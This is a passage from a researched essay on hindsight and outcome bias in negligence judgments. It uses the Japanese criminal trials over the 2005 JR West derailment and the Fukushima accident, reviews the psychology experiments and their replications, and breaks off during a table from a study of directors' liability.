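# Hindsight Bias and Ex Ante Risk Judgment in Prosecutions after Technological Catastrophes

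## What a criminal court must decide after a disaster

When a train derails or a reactor melts down and people die, a criminal court may have to decide whether someone responsible for safety committed a crime by failing to prevent it. Intent is seldom in dispute because nobody wanted the accident, so the usual charge is negligence, which depends on what the accused could have known and done beforehand. But the judges already know the outcome, and people who know an outcome tend to judge it more probable, or easier to foresee, than it looked before it happened. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. Lawyers call the position before the event, with the information then available, *ex ante*, and the position after it *ex post*.

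Two sets of Japanese trials show the difficulty. Courts tried former heads of the railway company JR West over a 2005 derailment, and former heads of the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) over the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident. They convicted nobody in seven rulings between 2012 and 2025.

### Foreseeability and avoidability

Criminal law mostly concerns intentional harm. Negligence is an exception, and Yamaguchi (2009), in *The Fundamental Principles of Criminal Law with Particular Focus on Negligence*, warns that the offence is inherently prone to being read too broadly because its definition does not require intent. Two duties limit it. A person must foresee the harmful consequence if it was reasonably foreseeable, and must avoid it if it was reasonably avoidable. Only someone who breaches both duties is negligent. The court must therefore decide whether a person in the accused's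 position could have anticipated the harm (foreseeability) and whether a measure open to the accused would have prevented it (avoidability).

The offence in both sets of trials was professional negligence, under Article 211 of the Penal Code. According to the English text in Japanese Law Translation's *Penal Code* (1907), a person who causes death or injury by failing to take the care their professional activities require faces up to five years in prison or a fine of up to one million yen. Ordinary negligence that causes a death carries only a fine of up to 500,000 yen. The heavier penalty for professional negligence goes with a special duty of care. Johnson, Fukurai and Hirayama (2020) explain in *Reflections on the TEPCO Trial* that Japanese judges hold that anyone who chooses to do potentially dangerous work, continuously and repeatedly, owes this duty to other people.

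Article 211 applies only to individuals. The former prosecutor Nobuo Gohara wrote in 2006, in *Pursuing Criminal Liability for Accidents in Japan*, that no provision allowed a court to punish a company, even when the accident arose from its business. Civil courts can make a company pay, and Johnson and colleagues report that by September 2019 TEPCO had lost all eight collective lawsuits over Fukushima that had reached judgment. To convict, however, a criminal court must find that a particular person broke a particular duty. Bereaved families objected to this requirement after the last of the railway rulings, and The Japan Times reported that the acquittals led to calls for a law making corporations criminally liable for large accidents.

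The foreseeability test concerns what the accused ought to have foreseen, so inattention is no defence. This is the standard reply to an old objection, described by Gohara, that the test seems to punish the manager who noticed a risk and did too little about it, while the manager who never noticed goes free. Gohara accepts the reply as a statement of the law but doubts that it describes practice. Japanese investigators rely heavily on confessions to prove foreseeability, and they get them most easily from people who knew of the danger and had tried to do something about it. If he is right, careful people are more exposed to criminal liability than the legal definition implies.

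Foreseeability and avoidability also depend on each other. A duty to avoid harm is a duty to take a specific step, such as fitting a brake or closing a plant, so the court must ask whether the accused could foresee enough to be obliged to take that step. The Tokyo High Court stated this principle in the Fukushima case, and the Supreme Court of Japan (2025) set it out when reviewing the judgment. A vague warning might oblige a manager to order an inspection but not to shut down a factory. For this reason, the criminal-law professor Masahide Maeda (2017) treats foreseeability as a matter of degree in *ＪＲ西日本脱線転覆事故と死傷結果の予見可能性*, a commentary on the railway case. In his account, the degree a court requires depends on how grave the expected harm is, how much precaution the public demands, and how easy the precaution would have been.

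The accused need not have been able to foresee every step that led to the disaster. In December 2000 the Supreme Court of Japan dismissed the appeal of a qualified technician over a fire in a railway tunnel near Osaka. While joining high-voltage cables, he had left out one of two kinds of copper earthing plate. Stray current that should have run into the ground instead flowed through part of a connector, where over a long period it burned a conducting path and eventually started the fire. The judges accepted that he might have been unable to foresee that path forming, but held it was enough that he could foresee that current flowing for a long time where it did not belong might start a fire.

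### Why the court must look from before the event

A duty of care has to guide people when they act. Nobody can obey a duty whose grounds come to light only afterwards, and a court that punished someone for breaking one would be punishing bad luck. Such punishment would not deter anyone either, and Yamaguchi writes that criminal law protects society by deterring wrongdoing. Courts therefore have to judge foreseeability *ex ante*. In the Fukushima case, the Supreme Court considered what information existed before the earthquake. In the railway case, it relied on the regulations and industry practice in place before the derailment.

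A trial for causing death can begin only after somebody has died, and the procedure works backwards from that death. According to Gohara, the police first inspect the scene. Investigators then look for the physical cause, often relying on the report of an official accident commission, before prosecutors work out who in the company should answer for it and for what kind of negligence. Interrogations tend to start with the employee nearest the accident and move up through the supervisors. When the case reaches a judge, the file traces one chain of events from the harm back to the accused. Before the accident, that chain was one of a great many that might have led to harm, and most of the others are missing from the record because nothing came of them.

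Rules made after a disaster can mislead in the same way. *Legislation Governing Railway Safety in Japan* (Adachi, 2025), a presentation by a transport ministry official, lists a new requirement that railways install automatic train stops at curves as one of the lessons of the 2005 derailment. These devices brake a train that passes a set point too fast. Every judge who tried the case knew of the requirement, but it reflects what the ministry learned from the derailment and is poor evidence of what a railway president should have known in 2004.

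The burden of proof makes the prosecution's task harder still, because a criminal court may convict only if the evidence proves each element of the offence, including foreseeability, beyond reasonable doubt. A judge who thinks the accused probably could have foreseen the disaster, but still sees a reasonable case that they could not, must acquit. In the Fukushima case, the trial court held that it could not find the necessary foreseeability beyond reasonable doubt, and the High Court agreed. The Supreme Court tested the High Court's conclusion against logic and experience and found nothing unreasonable in it. That decision is narrower than a finding that a tsunami of that size was unforeseeable, which is what Newsday (2025) reported. An acquittal of this kind leaves open the possibility that a more alert executive would have seen the danger.

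### The two disasters

At about 9:18 a.m. on 25 April 2005, a seven-car commuter train on JR West's Fukuchiyama Line entered a curve near Amagasaki, outside Osaka, at about 116 kilometres an hour, where the limit was 70. The train derailed and its first two cars hit an apartment building. The crash killed 106 passengers and the driver and injured 562 people. According to Adachi's summary, the driver probably braked late because he was listening to radio traffic between the conductor and the dispatcher and thinking up excuses for an earlier delay. That delay might have sent him to retraining, which drivers regarded as a punishment. The criminal charges concerned the track. As the Supreme Court of Japan (2017) recounts, JR West had rebuilt the curve in 1996 and cut its radius from 600 metres to 304. Trains could still run at 120 kilometres an hour on the straight before it, and the prosecution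 said a rapid train would overturn on the new curve at 105 to 110. The curve had no automatic train stop that would slow a speeding train. The prosecution argued that the accused should have ensured that one was installed.

The Fukushima Daiichi accident began on 11 March 2011 with a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off Japan's north-eastern coast. The tsunami that followed rose over the ground where the plant's turbine buildings stood, ten metres above the local reference level, and flooded the emergency power equipment. Three reactors lost their cooling and their cores overheated. The damaged fuel gave off hydrogen, which exploded in one reactor building on 12 March and in another on 14 March. Tens of thousands of residents lost their homes, jobs and communities, but the criminal charge covered only 13 people injured by the explosions and 44 whose deaths the prosecution traced to the evacuation.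 Of those 44, 43 died after long transfers and waits, and the other was a hospital patient who lost treatment when the doctors had to leave. The accused were TEPCO's former chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, and two former vice presidents, Ichiro Takekuro and Sakae Muto. The prosecution alleged that they could have foreseen a tsunami higher than the ten-metre ground but kept running the plant without adequate protection against one.

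### The rulings

Public prosecutors themselves charged only one person over the derailment, Masao Yamazaki. Claims Journal's *Japan Railway Chief Not Guilty in 2005 Derailment* (2012) identifies him as a former president of JR West, but the case against him rested on his earlier work as its head of safety. The other railway defendants, Masataka Ide, Shojiro Nanya and Takeshi Kakiuchi, had led the company in succession from 1992.

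Citizens' panels forced the trials of these three ex-presidents and of the TEPCO executives after prosecutors had declined to charge them. Each panel, called a Prosecution Review Commission, has eleven members drawn at random from the electoral roll. If at least eight vote for indictment in two successive reviews of a case, court-appointed lawyers must prosecute.

Maeda gives the dates of the railway rulings. The dates of the Fukushima rulings come from Johnson and colleagues and from the decisions of the Tokyo High Court (2023) and the Supreme Court.

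| Date | Court | Accused | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2012 | Kobe District Court | JR West's former head of safety | Acquitted; no appeal |
| 27 September 2013 | Kobe District Court | Three former JR West presidents | Acquitted |
| 27 March 2015 | Osaka High Court | The same three | Acquittals upheld |
| 12 June 2017 | Supreme Court | The same three | Acquittals final |
| 19 September 2019 | Tokyo District Court | Three former TEPCO executives | Acquitted |
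| 18 January 2023 | Tokyo High Court | The same three | Acquittals upheld |
| 5 March 2025 | Supreme Court | Muto and Takekuro (Katsumata had died in October 2024) | Acquittals final |

The seven acquittals do not show that negligence charges normally fail in Japan. Prosecutors there bring a case only when they are almost certain to win, and the conviction rate is close to 100 percent. The citizens' panels choose from cases that prosecutors declined to bring. Johnson and colleagues counted nine forced prosecutions from 2009 to the start of 2020, with thirteen defendants. Courts convicted two of them, a small-town mayor for assault and a teacher who had injured a pupil in a judo class. Weak cases could therefore explain much of the table, though they explain the first row less well because prosecutors chose that case themselves and lost.

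A senior position does not by itself protect a defendant either. On 22 May 2026 the Tokyo High Court upheld the convictions of a bus company's president and a former employee for the same offence of professional negligence. One of the company's coaches had gone off a mountain road at Karuizawa in 2016, killing 15 people, most of them students on their way to a ski resort (Jiji Press, *Bus Operators Found Guilty Again over 2016 Crash in Karuizawa*, 2026).

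The JR West and TEPCO cases raise the worry that judging people fairly, without hindsight, might make rare catastrophes unpunishable. Where accidents are common, a prosecutor can point to earlier crashes and to the rules that followed. Before a disaster that happens once in several generations, there may be little evidence except an estimate that experts dispute. Judges who take the *ex ante* position seriously will then find little to show that the disaster was foreseeable, and must give the accused the benefit of the doubt. The number of people killed plays no part in this reasoning, although Maeda's sliding scale suggests that it should carry some weight.

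## Hindsight bias, outcome bias and what an outcome can rightly teach

Judges have to recognise hindsight bias before they can set it aside, and it is only one of the ways knowing the outcome can mislead them. Outcome bias can also make a sensible decision look bad, even when nobody disputes the odds. But a disaster is also evidence about how dangerous something was, and a court that ignored everything it learned from the event would avoid these errors but also lose that evidence.

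### What hindsight bias is

*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012), a review of a field with more than 800 papers, describes the bias as a failure to recover the uncertainty that people felt before the event. Suppose that people with only the earlier information would give the event a probability of *p*, and that someone who knows the outcome estimates *p* as *q*. Hindsight bias is the tendency of *q* to exceed *p* when the event happened. Giving an event a probability of 100 percent after it has happened is correct, so measuring the bias requires asking people to estimate the earlier probability. That earlier probability, *p*, may itself be badly wrong. A court must also decide what a careful person should have estimated, which may be higher than what most people did estimate.

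Psychologists measure hindsight bias in two ways. In the memory design, people estimate a probability before the event and try to recall their estimate afterwards. In the hypothetical design, one group learns the outcome and another does not, and the informed group tries to answer as if it did not know. A judge in a disaster trial is like the informed group, with no estimate from before the event to compare with a present impression.

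Researchers now separate three components of hindsight bias: distorted memory of an earlier estimate ("I said it would happen"), felt inevitability (the sense that things had to turn out as they did) and felt foreseeability (the sense of having known what was coming). Groß and Bayen (2021), in *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, measured inevitability by agreement with statements such as "Under the given circumstances the outcome of the situation is essentially determined", and foreseeability by agreement with "I knew how the situation would turn out". They treat the components as independent, any of which can occur alone. Roese and Vohs instead propose a hierarchy in which foreseeability depends on inevitability and inevitability depends on memory, though they call the evidence for it sparse.

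The components of hindsight bias can move in opposite directions, particularly when people look back on their own failures. Groß and Bayen describe an experiment in which participants lost fictitious money on a risky share purchase and then rated the loss as less foreseeable than they had before it happened. In another, people who missed an attractive deal came to see the failure as more inevitable. Both reactions would reduce self-blame, although the evidence that they serve this purpose is mixed. If they do, an executive may honestly underestimate how much he could have foreseen while outsiders overestimate it.

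Felt foreseeability also differs slightly from legal foreseeability. In questionnaires, psychologists ask people whether they themselves saw the outcome coming, whereas a criminal court asks whether someone else could have seen it coming.

### Fischhoff's experiments

The research began with Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, published in 1975 and reprinted in 2003. In its first experiment, students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know well. One passage described the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, another a near-riot in Atlanta, and two others psychotherapy patients. Each passage came with four possible outcomes. Fischhoff randomly assigned the students to five groups. One group read only the passage. The other four were each told that a different outcome had occurred, so three of them received false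 information. All the students then estimated the probability of each outcome, with the four estimates adding up to 100 percent.

Among the English-speaking students, those who did not know how the war ended put the probability of a British victory at 33.8 percent on average, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57.2 percent. The estimate for a Gurkha victory rose from 21.3 to 38.4 percent among students who had been falsely told that the Gurkhas won. Since false reports also raised the estimates, the students cannot simply have been recognising which outcome the evidence favoured.

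The outcome also changed which evidence seemed to matter. One sentence in the passage said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Hebrew-speaking students who believed the British had won rated its relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.11 for those who believed the Gurkhas had won and 4.28 for those given no outcome. A warning in a company's files can likewise seem more important after a disaster. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote of the attack on Pearl Harbor that a signal is clear after the event but "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings" before it.

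Fischhoff had only asked students how probable the outcome was in light of the passage, so they might have thought it proper to use their knowledge of what happened. His two further experiments ruled out that explanation. In one, he asked 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. In the other, he asked 94 students to guess the answers of students elsewhere, and those who had read an outcome knew that the others had not.

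| Experiment | What informed students estimated | Reported outcomes with a higher average probability | Average rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The probability, given the passage | 24 of 24 | 10.8 |
| 2 | Their own answer, had they not known | 13 of 16 | 9.2 |
| 3 | The answers of others who did not know | 14 of 16 | 8.7 |

Asking people to disregard the outcome reduced hindsight bias only slightly, and the reductions were not statistically significant. Fischhoff concluded that people are either unaware of the effect or unable to undo it. His experiments could not establish which, though he thought unawareness the more natural explanation. The third experiment most closely resembles a trial, because the students attributed to outsiders a view that the students themselves held only in hindsight. It is also better controlled than the second, for which Fischhoff took his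 uninformed comparison group from the first experiment.

He found the memory component in a separate study with Ruth Beyth. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, people estimated the chances of events such as a meeting with Mao. Two weeks to six months after the trips, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to the events they believed had occurred.

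These effects are moderate. Only 2.1 percent of informed students in the first experiment called the reported outcome certain. On average, being told that an outcome had occurred roughly doubled the odds students gave it, with larger shifts for less likely outcomes. The results do not show how large the shift would be for a disaster with a starting probability of one in many thousands, because uninformed students gave even the least likely outcome an average probability of 6.3 percent.

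Fischhoff favoured the explanation that people immediately fit an outcome into everything else they know about the event, which makes another ending hard to imagine. He suggested that they may instead reason backwards from the outcome to the situation before it. That can hide the other ways things might have gone, much as solving a maze backwards hides the wrong turnings. In later work reviewed by Roese and Vohs, hindsight bias was stronger when an outcome had a straightforward causal explanation, and a surprising outcome strengthened it only if people managed to explain the surprise. An accident investigation exists to provide such an explanation, so a court that understands a disaster well may find it especially hard to see how uncertain the outcome was beforehand.

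### Outcome bias and moral luck

A judge who knew exactly how likely the harm had looked could still treat the accused unfairly because of how things turned out. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, isolated this problem by telling participants the probabilities. In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients died from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. Participants rated the quality of the thinking behind the decision from +3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died.

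The same 20 undergraduates rated both versions, along with other medical decisions, and Baron and Hershey placed matching cases far apart in the questionnaire. Across seven pairs that differed only in the outcome, success raised the rating by an average of 0.70 points. Participants rated the successful decision higher in 44 percent of the comparisons and the same in 46 percent. Many said that they remembered and repeated their earlier answers, which would have reduced the difference. Across the whole series of studies, participants who were asked thought they should not take outcomes into account, yet they had done so.

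Hindsight bias and outcome bias can compound each other. A judge may first overestimate how probable the harm looked beforehand, and then think worse of the decision than even that inflated probability would justify.

Philosophers debate whether an outcome can properly change how much blame a person deserves, a problem they call resultant moral luck. In *Dissolving the Puzzle of Resultant Moral Luck*, Levy (2015) describes two equally drunk drivers who skid on ice and slide into a tree. One of them hits a child on the way. Most people are inclined to blame that driver more, but also feel that two people who behaved identically must deserve the same blame. Levy thinks the extra blame comes from an evolved habit of treating harm as a sign of bad intentions or indifference, which made sense because people hide their motives. He admits that this evolutionary explanation is somewhat speculative.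 He concludes that harm is an unreliable guide to what a person thought, and that we should rely on better evidence wherever it exists.

Criminal liability can depend partly on luck. The Japanese offence of professional negligence requires a death or an injury, so a manager whose equally careless decision hurts nobody cannot be charged with it. Criminal law can consistently require harm for the offence while forbidding the court to treat that harm as proof of carelessness. But this is psychologically difficult for judges, who must give the deaths full weight when deciding whether the harm requirement is met and none when deciding whether the accused was careless.

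### How a bad outcome becomes negligence

In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń studied how knowing an outcome changes people's judgments of its probability, and how those judgments in turn affect their judgments of negligence and blame. They ran ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants, recording their methods and planned analyses in advance. In the main story, a strawberry farmer named Ms. Russel houses her workers near a river that flooded two years ago. She has paid for flood protection in previous years, but this year she expects no flood and spends the money on the workers' kitchens. In one version the river stays low, and in the other an unexpected downpour floods the houses and kills a worker and his two children.

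The first experiment had 169 participants after exclusions, and each read only one version. Kneer and Skoczeń report the differences as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two group averages divided by the spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 is large. Participants who read about the deaths rated the objective probability of a flood higher (*d* = 0.66). They agreed less that Ms. Russel had good reasons to expect no flood (0.78), which was the measure of how probable a flood was from her point of view. They agreed more that she should have been aware of a substantial risk (0.61), which was the measure of negligence, and they blamed her more (0.70). The largest difference was in how much punishment they thought she deserved (1.18).

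Kneer and Skoczeń's mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through an intermediate judgment, suggested that the deaths made Ms. Russel's confidence look less reasonable, which made her look more negligent and therefore more blameworthy. After accounting for those steps, they found no significant direct effect of the outcome on blame. But about two thirds of the effect on punishment came directly from the outcome. Mediation analysis cannot establish the causal order by itself, and participants always answered the probability questions first. One of the debiasing tests in the same series supports that order, however, because negligence ratings no longer differed significantly between outcomes when an expert witness stated the probability.

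The results were similar for a second story, in which a man speeds through an intersection on a usually deserted road and either meets nobody or hits another car. The main exception was that the outcome made no significant difference to judgments of recklessness, meaning that the driver actually knew of a substantial risk.

To test whether these differences are a bias or reflect a belief that outcomes ought to count, Kneer and Skoczeń showed 84 people both versions of the flood story together, with a different farmer in each. Most of the differences became very small. About 80 percent of participants judged the two farmers equally negligent, and about as many gave the two floods the same probability, allowing for five points of imprecision in the on-screen slider. Only 49 percent thought the farmers deserved the same punishment. Kneer and Skoczeń infer that people regard probability and negligence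 as independent of the outcome, and so err by their own standards when they see a single case. But people seem to think that the outcome should affect punishment, though perhaps less than it does when they see only the bad case.

The inference is weaker for objective probability than for the other judgments. Someone who reads only about the flood has learned something about the river, and may reasonably conclude that floods there are more common than they seemed. Someone who reads both stories has the same information about both farms and should give equal answers anyway, so equal answers do not prove that the higher estimate in the single case was a mistake. But the story sets out Ms. Russel's reasons for expecting no flood, and a later flood could not change them. In the flood story, the outcome affected blame through readers' judgment of those reasons.

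### How well the effects replicate

Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 participants and found a clear effect (*d* = 0.60). They also repeated an experiment from Slovic and Fischhoff (1977), *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, with 608 participants. The original asked about scientific studies, such as whether a female rat would show maternal behaviour after an injection of a mother rat's blood. People who believed they knew a study's result thought it more likely that a repeat of the study would give the same result. Chen and colleagues found this effect too (*d* = 0.40).

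A preregistered Brazilian study, reported in the preprint *Hindsight Bias* (Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo, 2025), also repeated Fischhoff's second experiment, with 431 participants, but found no significant difference between informed and uninformed judgments. Pooling all the study's comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12, though the printed confidence interval, 0.07 to 0.37, is oddly lopsided and may contain a misprint. The open-science organisation FORRT lists another failed replication of Fischhoff's 1975 paper, by Pinto in 2024, but its title and reported result are so close to those of the Brazilian preprint that the two may describe the same data.

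*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) reports a preregistered replication of Baron and Hershey's first experiment on outcome bias. The effect appeared again, this time with 692 online participants, compared with 20 in the original.

Kneer and Skoczeń cite two general meta-analyses of hindsight bias, by Christensen-Szalanski and Willham in 1991 and by Guilbault and colleagues in 2004. Both are too old to include any of these replications. A more recent meta-analysis by Groß and Pachur, which Groß and Bayen summarise, found that older adults remember their original estimates less well than young adults do, and that the correct answer biases them more when they try to reconstruct those estimates. This is weak evidence about senior judges, because the studies mostly tested memory for answers to general-knowledge questions, a very different task from judging what somebody else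 could have foreseen.

Hindsight bias is probably real, since many studies have found it across many tasks, but its size is much less certain. Two versions of what was meant to be the same experiment found effect sizes of 0.60 and 0.12, which is a good reason not to assume that judges overestimate foreseeability by any particular amount.

### What an outcome can rightly teach

Fischhoff accepted that learning an outcome can justify some revision of a probability estimate. He imagined a judge who knows of four indistinguishable wars, two of them won by the Gurkhas, and then hears of another Gurkha victory. The judge may properly raise the estimated chance of a Gurkha victory above 50 percent. Baron and Hershey make the same point with playing cards. A player who draws a red card from a deck of unknown make-up learns something about how many red cards it holds, but would learn nothing new by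 drawing one from an ordinary deck and putting it back. An outcome is informative when people were unsure of the underlying odds, as they normally are with rare hazards.

Suppose that before an event, a well-informed person has a 90 percent credence (degree of belief) that its yearly probability is 1 in 100,000, and a 10 percent credence that it is 1 in 1,000. Within a year the event happens. Bayes' rule gives the new credence in the higher hazard. Multiply each earlier credence by the probability that hazard gave to the event, then take the higher hazard's share of the total:

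(0.10 × 0.001) ÷ (0.10 × 0.001 + 0.90 × 0.00001) = 0.000100 ÷ 0.000109 ≈ 0.92

| | Before the event | After the event |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that the yearly hazard is 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 92% |
| Credence that the yearly hazard is 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 8% |
| Overall estimate of the yearly probability | About 1 in 9,200 | About 1 in 1,100 |

The change is large because the event was a hundred times more likely under the higher hazard than under the lower one. Anyone deciding now whether to run a similar plant should use the right-hand column.

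It is a mistake to attribute the 92 percent to the person who decided before the event. That person had a 10 percent credence in the higher hazard and, in this example, could not have reached 92 percent by considering the same information more carefully. The mistake is easy to make because "the yearly hazard was probably 1 in 1,000" is in the past tense and so sounds like a description of the earlier situation. That belief is reasonable after the event, but the evidence available beforehand supported the opposite belief.

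The earlier decision may still have been wrong. If the possible harm was very large, a 10 percent credence in a hazard of 1 in 1,000 might have been reason enough to take precautions. But that criticism is based on the 10 percent credence, and it would be just as sound if the event had never happened.

A long record without accidents would hardly change the figures. If the person started with the same credences and the event came after 39 quiet years, the credence in the higher hazard would be about 91 percent. Even with a hazard of 1 in 1,000 a year, the chance of 39 quiet years is about 96 percent, so those years gave little evidence about which hazard the person faced.

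According to Roese and Vohs, new knowledge is useful when people apply it to present actions and future plans, but misleading when they use it to assess someone who did not have it. Japan's later requirement for automatic train stops at curves is an example of the useful application.

Some evidence suggests that hindsight bias and learning come from the same mental process. Kreis, Hermann and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating*, set out to extend an earlier study of people's estimates of country populations. In that study, participants showed hindsight bias even when they had learned only the populations of other countries, and their estimates for new countries also improved. If this holds more widely, hindsight bias is partly a by-product of learning, and a judge cannot avoid it just by being more intelligent or better informed about the accident.

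### When the outcome is evidence about the decision

The example assumed that everyone knows what the earlier person believed. Often nobody does, and then the outcome can be fair evidence about the decision itself. Suppose that 10 percent of the companies running some process are careless and have a yearly accident rate of 1 in 1,000, while the careful ones have a rate of 1 in 100,000. If an investigator knows only that a company has had an accident, the probability that it was careless is about 92 percent, by the same arithmetic as before. This conclusion is about how the company behaved before the accident, and reaching it involves no hindsight bias.

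Baron and Hershey use the term actor information for what only the person deciding could know. When there is a lot of it, people judging the decision can legitimately infer some of it from the outcome. Baron and Hershey mention an earlier experiment in which nurses read about a colleague who had left a bed rail down. Those who learned that the patient fell out judged a fall to have been more probable. This may have been hindsight bias, but the nurses may also have inferred from the fall that the patient had been restless, which the colleague could have seen. Baron and Hershey think it reasonable, when nothing else is known, to start from the hypothesis that a bad outcome, such as a space-shuttle accident, came from bad decisions. The case for using outcomes is stronger when the people who made the decision have a motive to hide what they knew, as defendants do.

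The inference gets weaker as direct evidence comes in. A court that has the accused's emails, the meeting minutes and the reports on his desk no longer needs to guess from the accident what kind of manager he was. If the judge knows everything the accused knew, the outcome adds nothing, and any effect it still has on the judgment is bias. Baron and Hershey designed their experiments to create this situation. Real trials fall short of it because people forget conversations and do not write down everything they notice.

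How much an accident reveals about carelessness also depends on its cause. Careless maintenance makes a brake failure more likely, so a brake failure is some evidence of careless maintenance. An earthquake is not evidence of careless management at a power company, because careless management does not make earthquakes more likely. Seismologists can learn from the earthquake about the fault that caused it, but a court cannot learn from it whether the managers had read the seismologists' earlier reports. Damage to the plant may show that its defences were too weak, but it does not show what the managers had reason to believe when they approved those defences. The court can usually establish what the defences were from the design documents, without relying on the damage.

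Even where the inference is sound, it gives a court only a starting point. Every disaster trial follows a disaster, so the fact that one occurred cannot help distinguish careless defendants from careful ones. In the example with the companies, about 8 percent of those that had an accident were careful, and a court that convicted on the accident alone would convict every careful company among them.

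## Outcome knowledge in jurors and judges, and attempts to correct for it

In experiments, a clear legal rule gave mock jurors little protection against hindsight bias, and results for judges and lawyers have been mixed. There was reason to think a rule or training might keep the bias out of a verdict, because jurors get a legal test and hours of evidence, and judges decide such questions for a living. Fischhoff's students had read only a short passage about an obscure war and had no legal rule to apply.

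### A flood judged beforehand and afterwards

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, presented people with the same decision before and after an accident. In their scenario, the city of Duluth has built a drawbridge and must decide whether to pay an operator to watch it in winter, when boats do not use the river. Ice or debris could jam beneath the bridge and flood the land upstream unless someone raised it in time.

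Participants had to apply a test of reasonable care that American lawyers trace to Judge Learned Hand. Under this test, failing to take a precaution is negligent if the precaution would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability, or *B* < *P* × *L*. The operator would cost $100,000 a year (*B*) and a flood would do $1 million of damage (*L*), so participants only had to estimate the yearly probability of a preventable flood (*P*). The city ought to hire the operator if *P* is above 10 percent.

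Seventy-six Stanford undergraduates listened to a half-hour recording with slides. One group heard a planning committee discuss whether to hire a bridge operator and then voted on the question. The others heard a civil trial in which a bakery owner sued the city. The city had decided against hiring an operator, and in the bridge's first winter a loose barge and ice had dammed the river and flooded the bakery. The same actors gave almost the same testimony in every version. A meteorologist said that the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, but never the height of the new bridge. A dock inspector had seen no boat break loose in winter in his ten years on the job. His retired predecessor thought it had happened four or five times in 40 years, but could not recall the occasions.

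On the committee, 6 of 25 participants (24 percent) voted to hire the operator. In the ordinary version of the trial, 15 of 26 jurors (58 percent) held the city liable for not having hired one. This gap of 34 percentage points remained even though the judge in the recording had told these jurors to assess the probability from the information available when the city made its decision, "not as of now", which is roughly what the law requires of a real court.

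The gap would probably be smaller in many real cases. Committee members who voted against the operator put the yearly chance of a flood at 7 percent on average, close to the 10 percent threshold, so a modest shift in perceived probability could change many votes. The same shift might change no verdicts where the evidence put the risk far from the threshold. The groups were also small, so by a standard calculation the true difference could be anywhere from about 8 to 59 points. The mock jurors heard nothing about the burden of proof, which Kamin and Rachlinski admit may have enlarged the effect.

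Jurors may also be thinking about who should pay for the bakery's loss. Kamin and Rachlinski reply that the jurors gave higher probabilities as well as harsher verdicts. But jurors who held the city liable gave an average probability of 17.8 percent, little more than the 15.9 percent from committee members who voted for the operator. Some jurors may have decided on liability first and then chosen a probability high enough to justify it, and Kamin and Rachlinski concede that the data arguably cannot exclude this.

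The experiment also does not show which group was nearer the truth. People may underestimate dangers that have not yet materialised, an error Kamin and Rachlinski call foresight bias. They answer that the law requires courts to judge defendants by what looked reasonable beforehand, so a harsher standard would still be unfair. But the committee's vote shows only how people normally judge such a risk, and a careful person might have worried more about floods.

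Other mock-juror studies had similar results. Hastie, Schkade and Payne made the same kind of comparison in 1999 using a railway derailment, and later reviewers consider their findings similar. In a 1996 study by Susan and Gary LaBine, participants judged therapists who had taken some precautions against a potentially violent patient, such as alerting the police. Peters (1999), in *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability*, reports that participants who learned the patient had become violent thought the violence more foreseeable and were more likely to conclude that the therapist should have done more.

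### Judges and other professionals

A 2016 experiment by Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan came closest to the situation in a criminal court. They gave 84 German judges a criminal negligence case, either with or without its outcome. According to the summary in Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, judges who knew the outcome found the harm significantly more foreseeable and were more likely to find the defendant negligent. A mediation analysis traced the difference in verdicts to the difference in foreseeability. The judges were fairly junior, with an average age of 31 and one to eight years of trial experience.

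However, knowing the outcome made no significant difference when Oeberst and Goeckenjan asked whether some general kind of harm had been foreseeable. They suggest that the informed judges were thinking of the actual harm, while the others had to guess what was meant. Another possibility is that both groups saw that the conduct was dangerous, and the outcome mainly changed which danger looked obvious. If so, hindsight bias would distort judgments more under a rule that requires the accused to have foreseen something close to the actual accident.

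American judges have shown hindsight bias in some tasks but not in others. *Finding Error* (Sanchirico, 2003) cites a 2001 study by Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich as finding that judges have the bias. In 2005 the same researchers reported that when judges were asked whether the police had had good enough grounds for a search, what the search turned up made no difference to their answers. By contrast, students and people called for jury service in a 1989 study were more sympathetic to a man suing the police over an allegedly illegal search if the officers had found nothing. Judges may do better because they rule on searches often and have precedents to compare them with, advantages that a judge trying a nuclear accident lacks.

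*Hindsight bias and outcome bias in judging directors' liability* (Strohmaier, Pluut and colleagues, 2020) reports by far the largest of these experiments. The participants belonged to two international associations of insolvency specialists. Most were lawyers, and few were judges (49 of 727 people in the first study and 24 of 1,002 in the second). They read about 400 words on a listed company in financial trouble, whose new chief executive proposes a risky rescue plan. Some learned nothing more. Others read that the company went bankrupt, and had to estimate how likely bankruptcy had been when the chief executive presented the plan. The second study also had a group who read that the plan succeeded. The figures below exclude people who read the case too fast, which reduced the samples to 633 and 836.

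| Judgment | Outcome unknown | After reading of the bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| First study: chance of bankruptcy | 48.5% | 52.1% |
| First study: quality of the plan (1 best, 11 worst) | 4.8 | 6.2 |
| First study: chief executive's legal responsibility (1 to 7) | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Second study: chance of bankruptcy | 34.0% | 41.9% |
| Second study: quality of the plan (1 best, 7 worst) | 3.6 | 4.5 |
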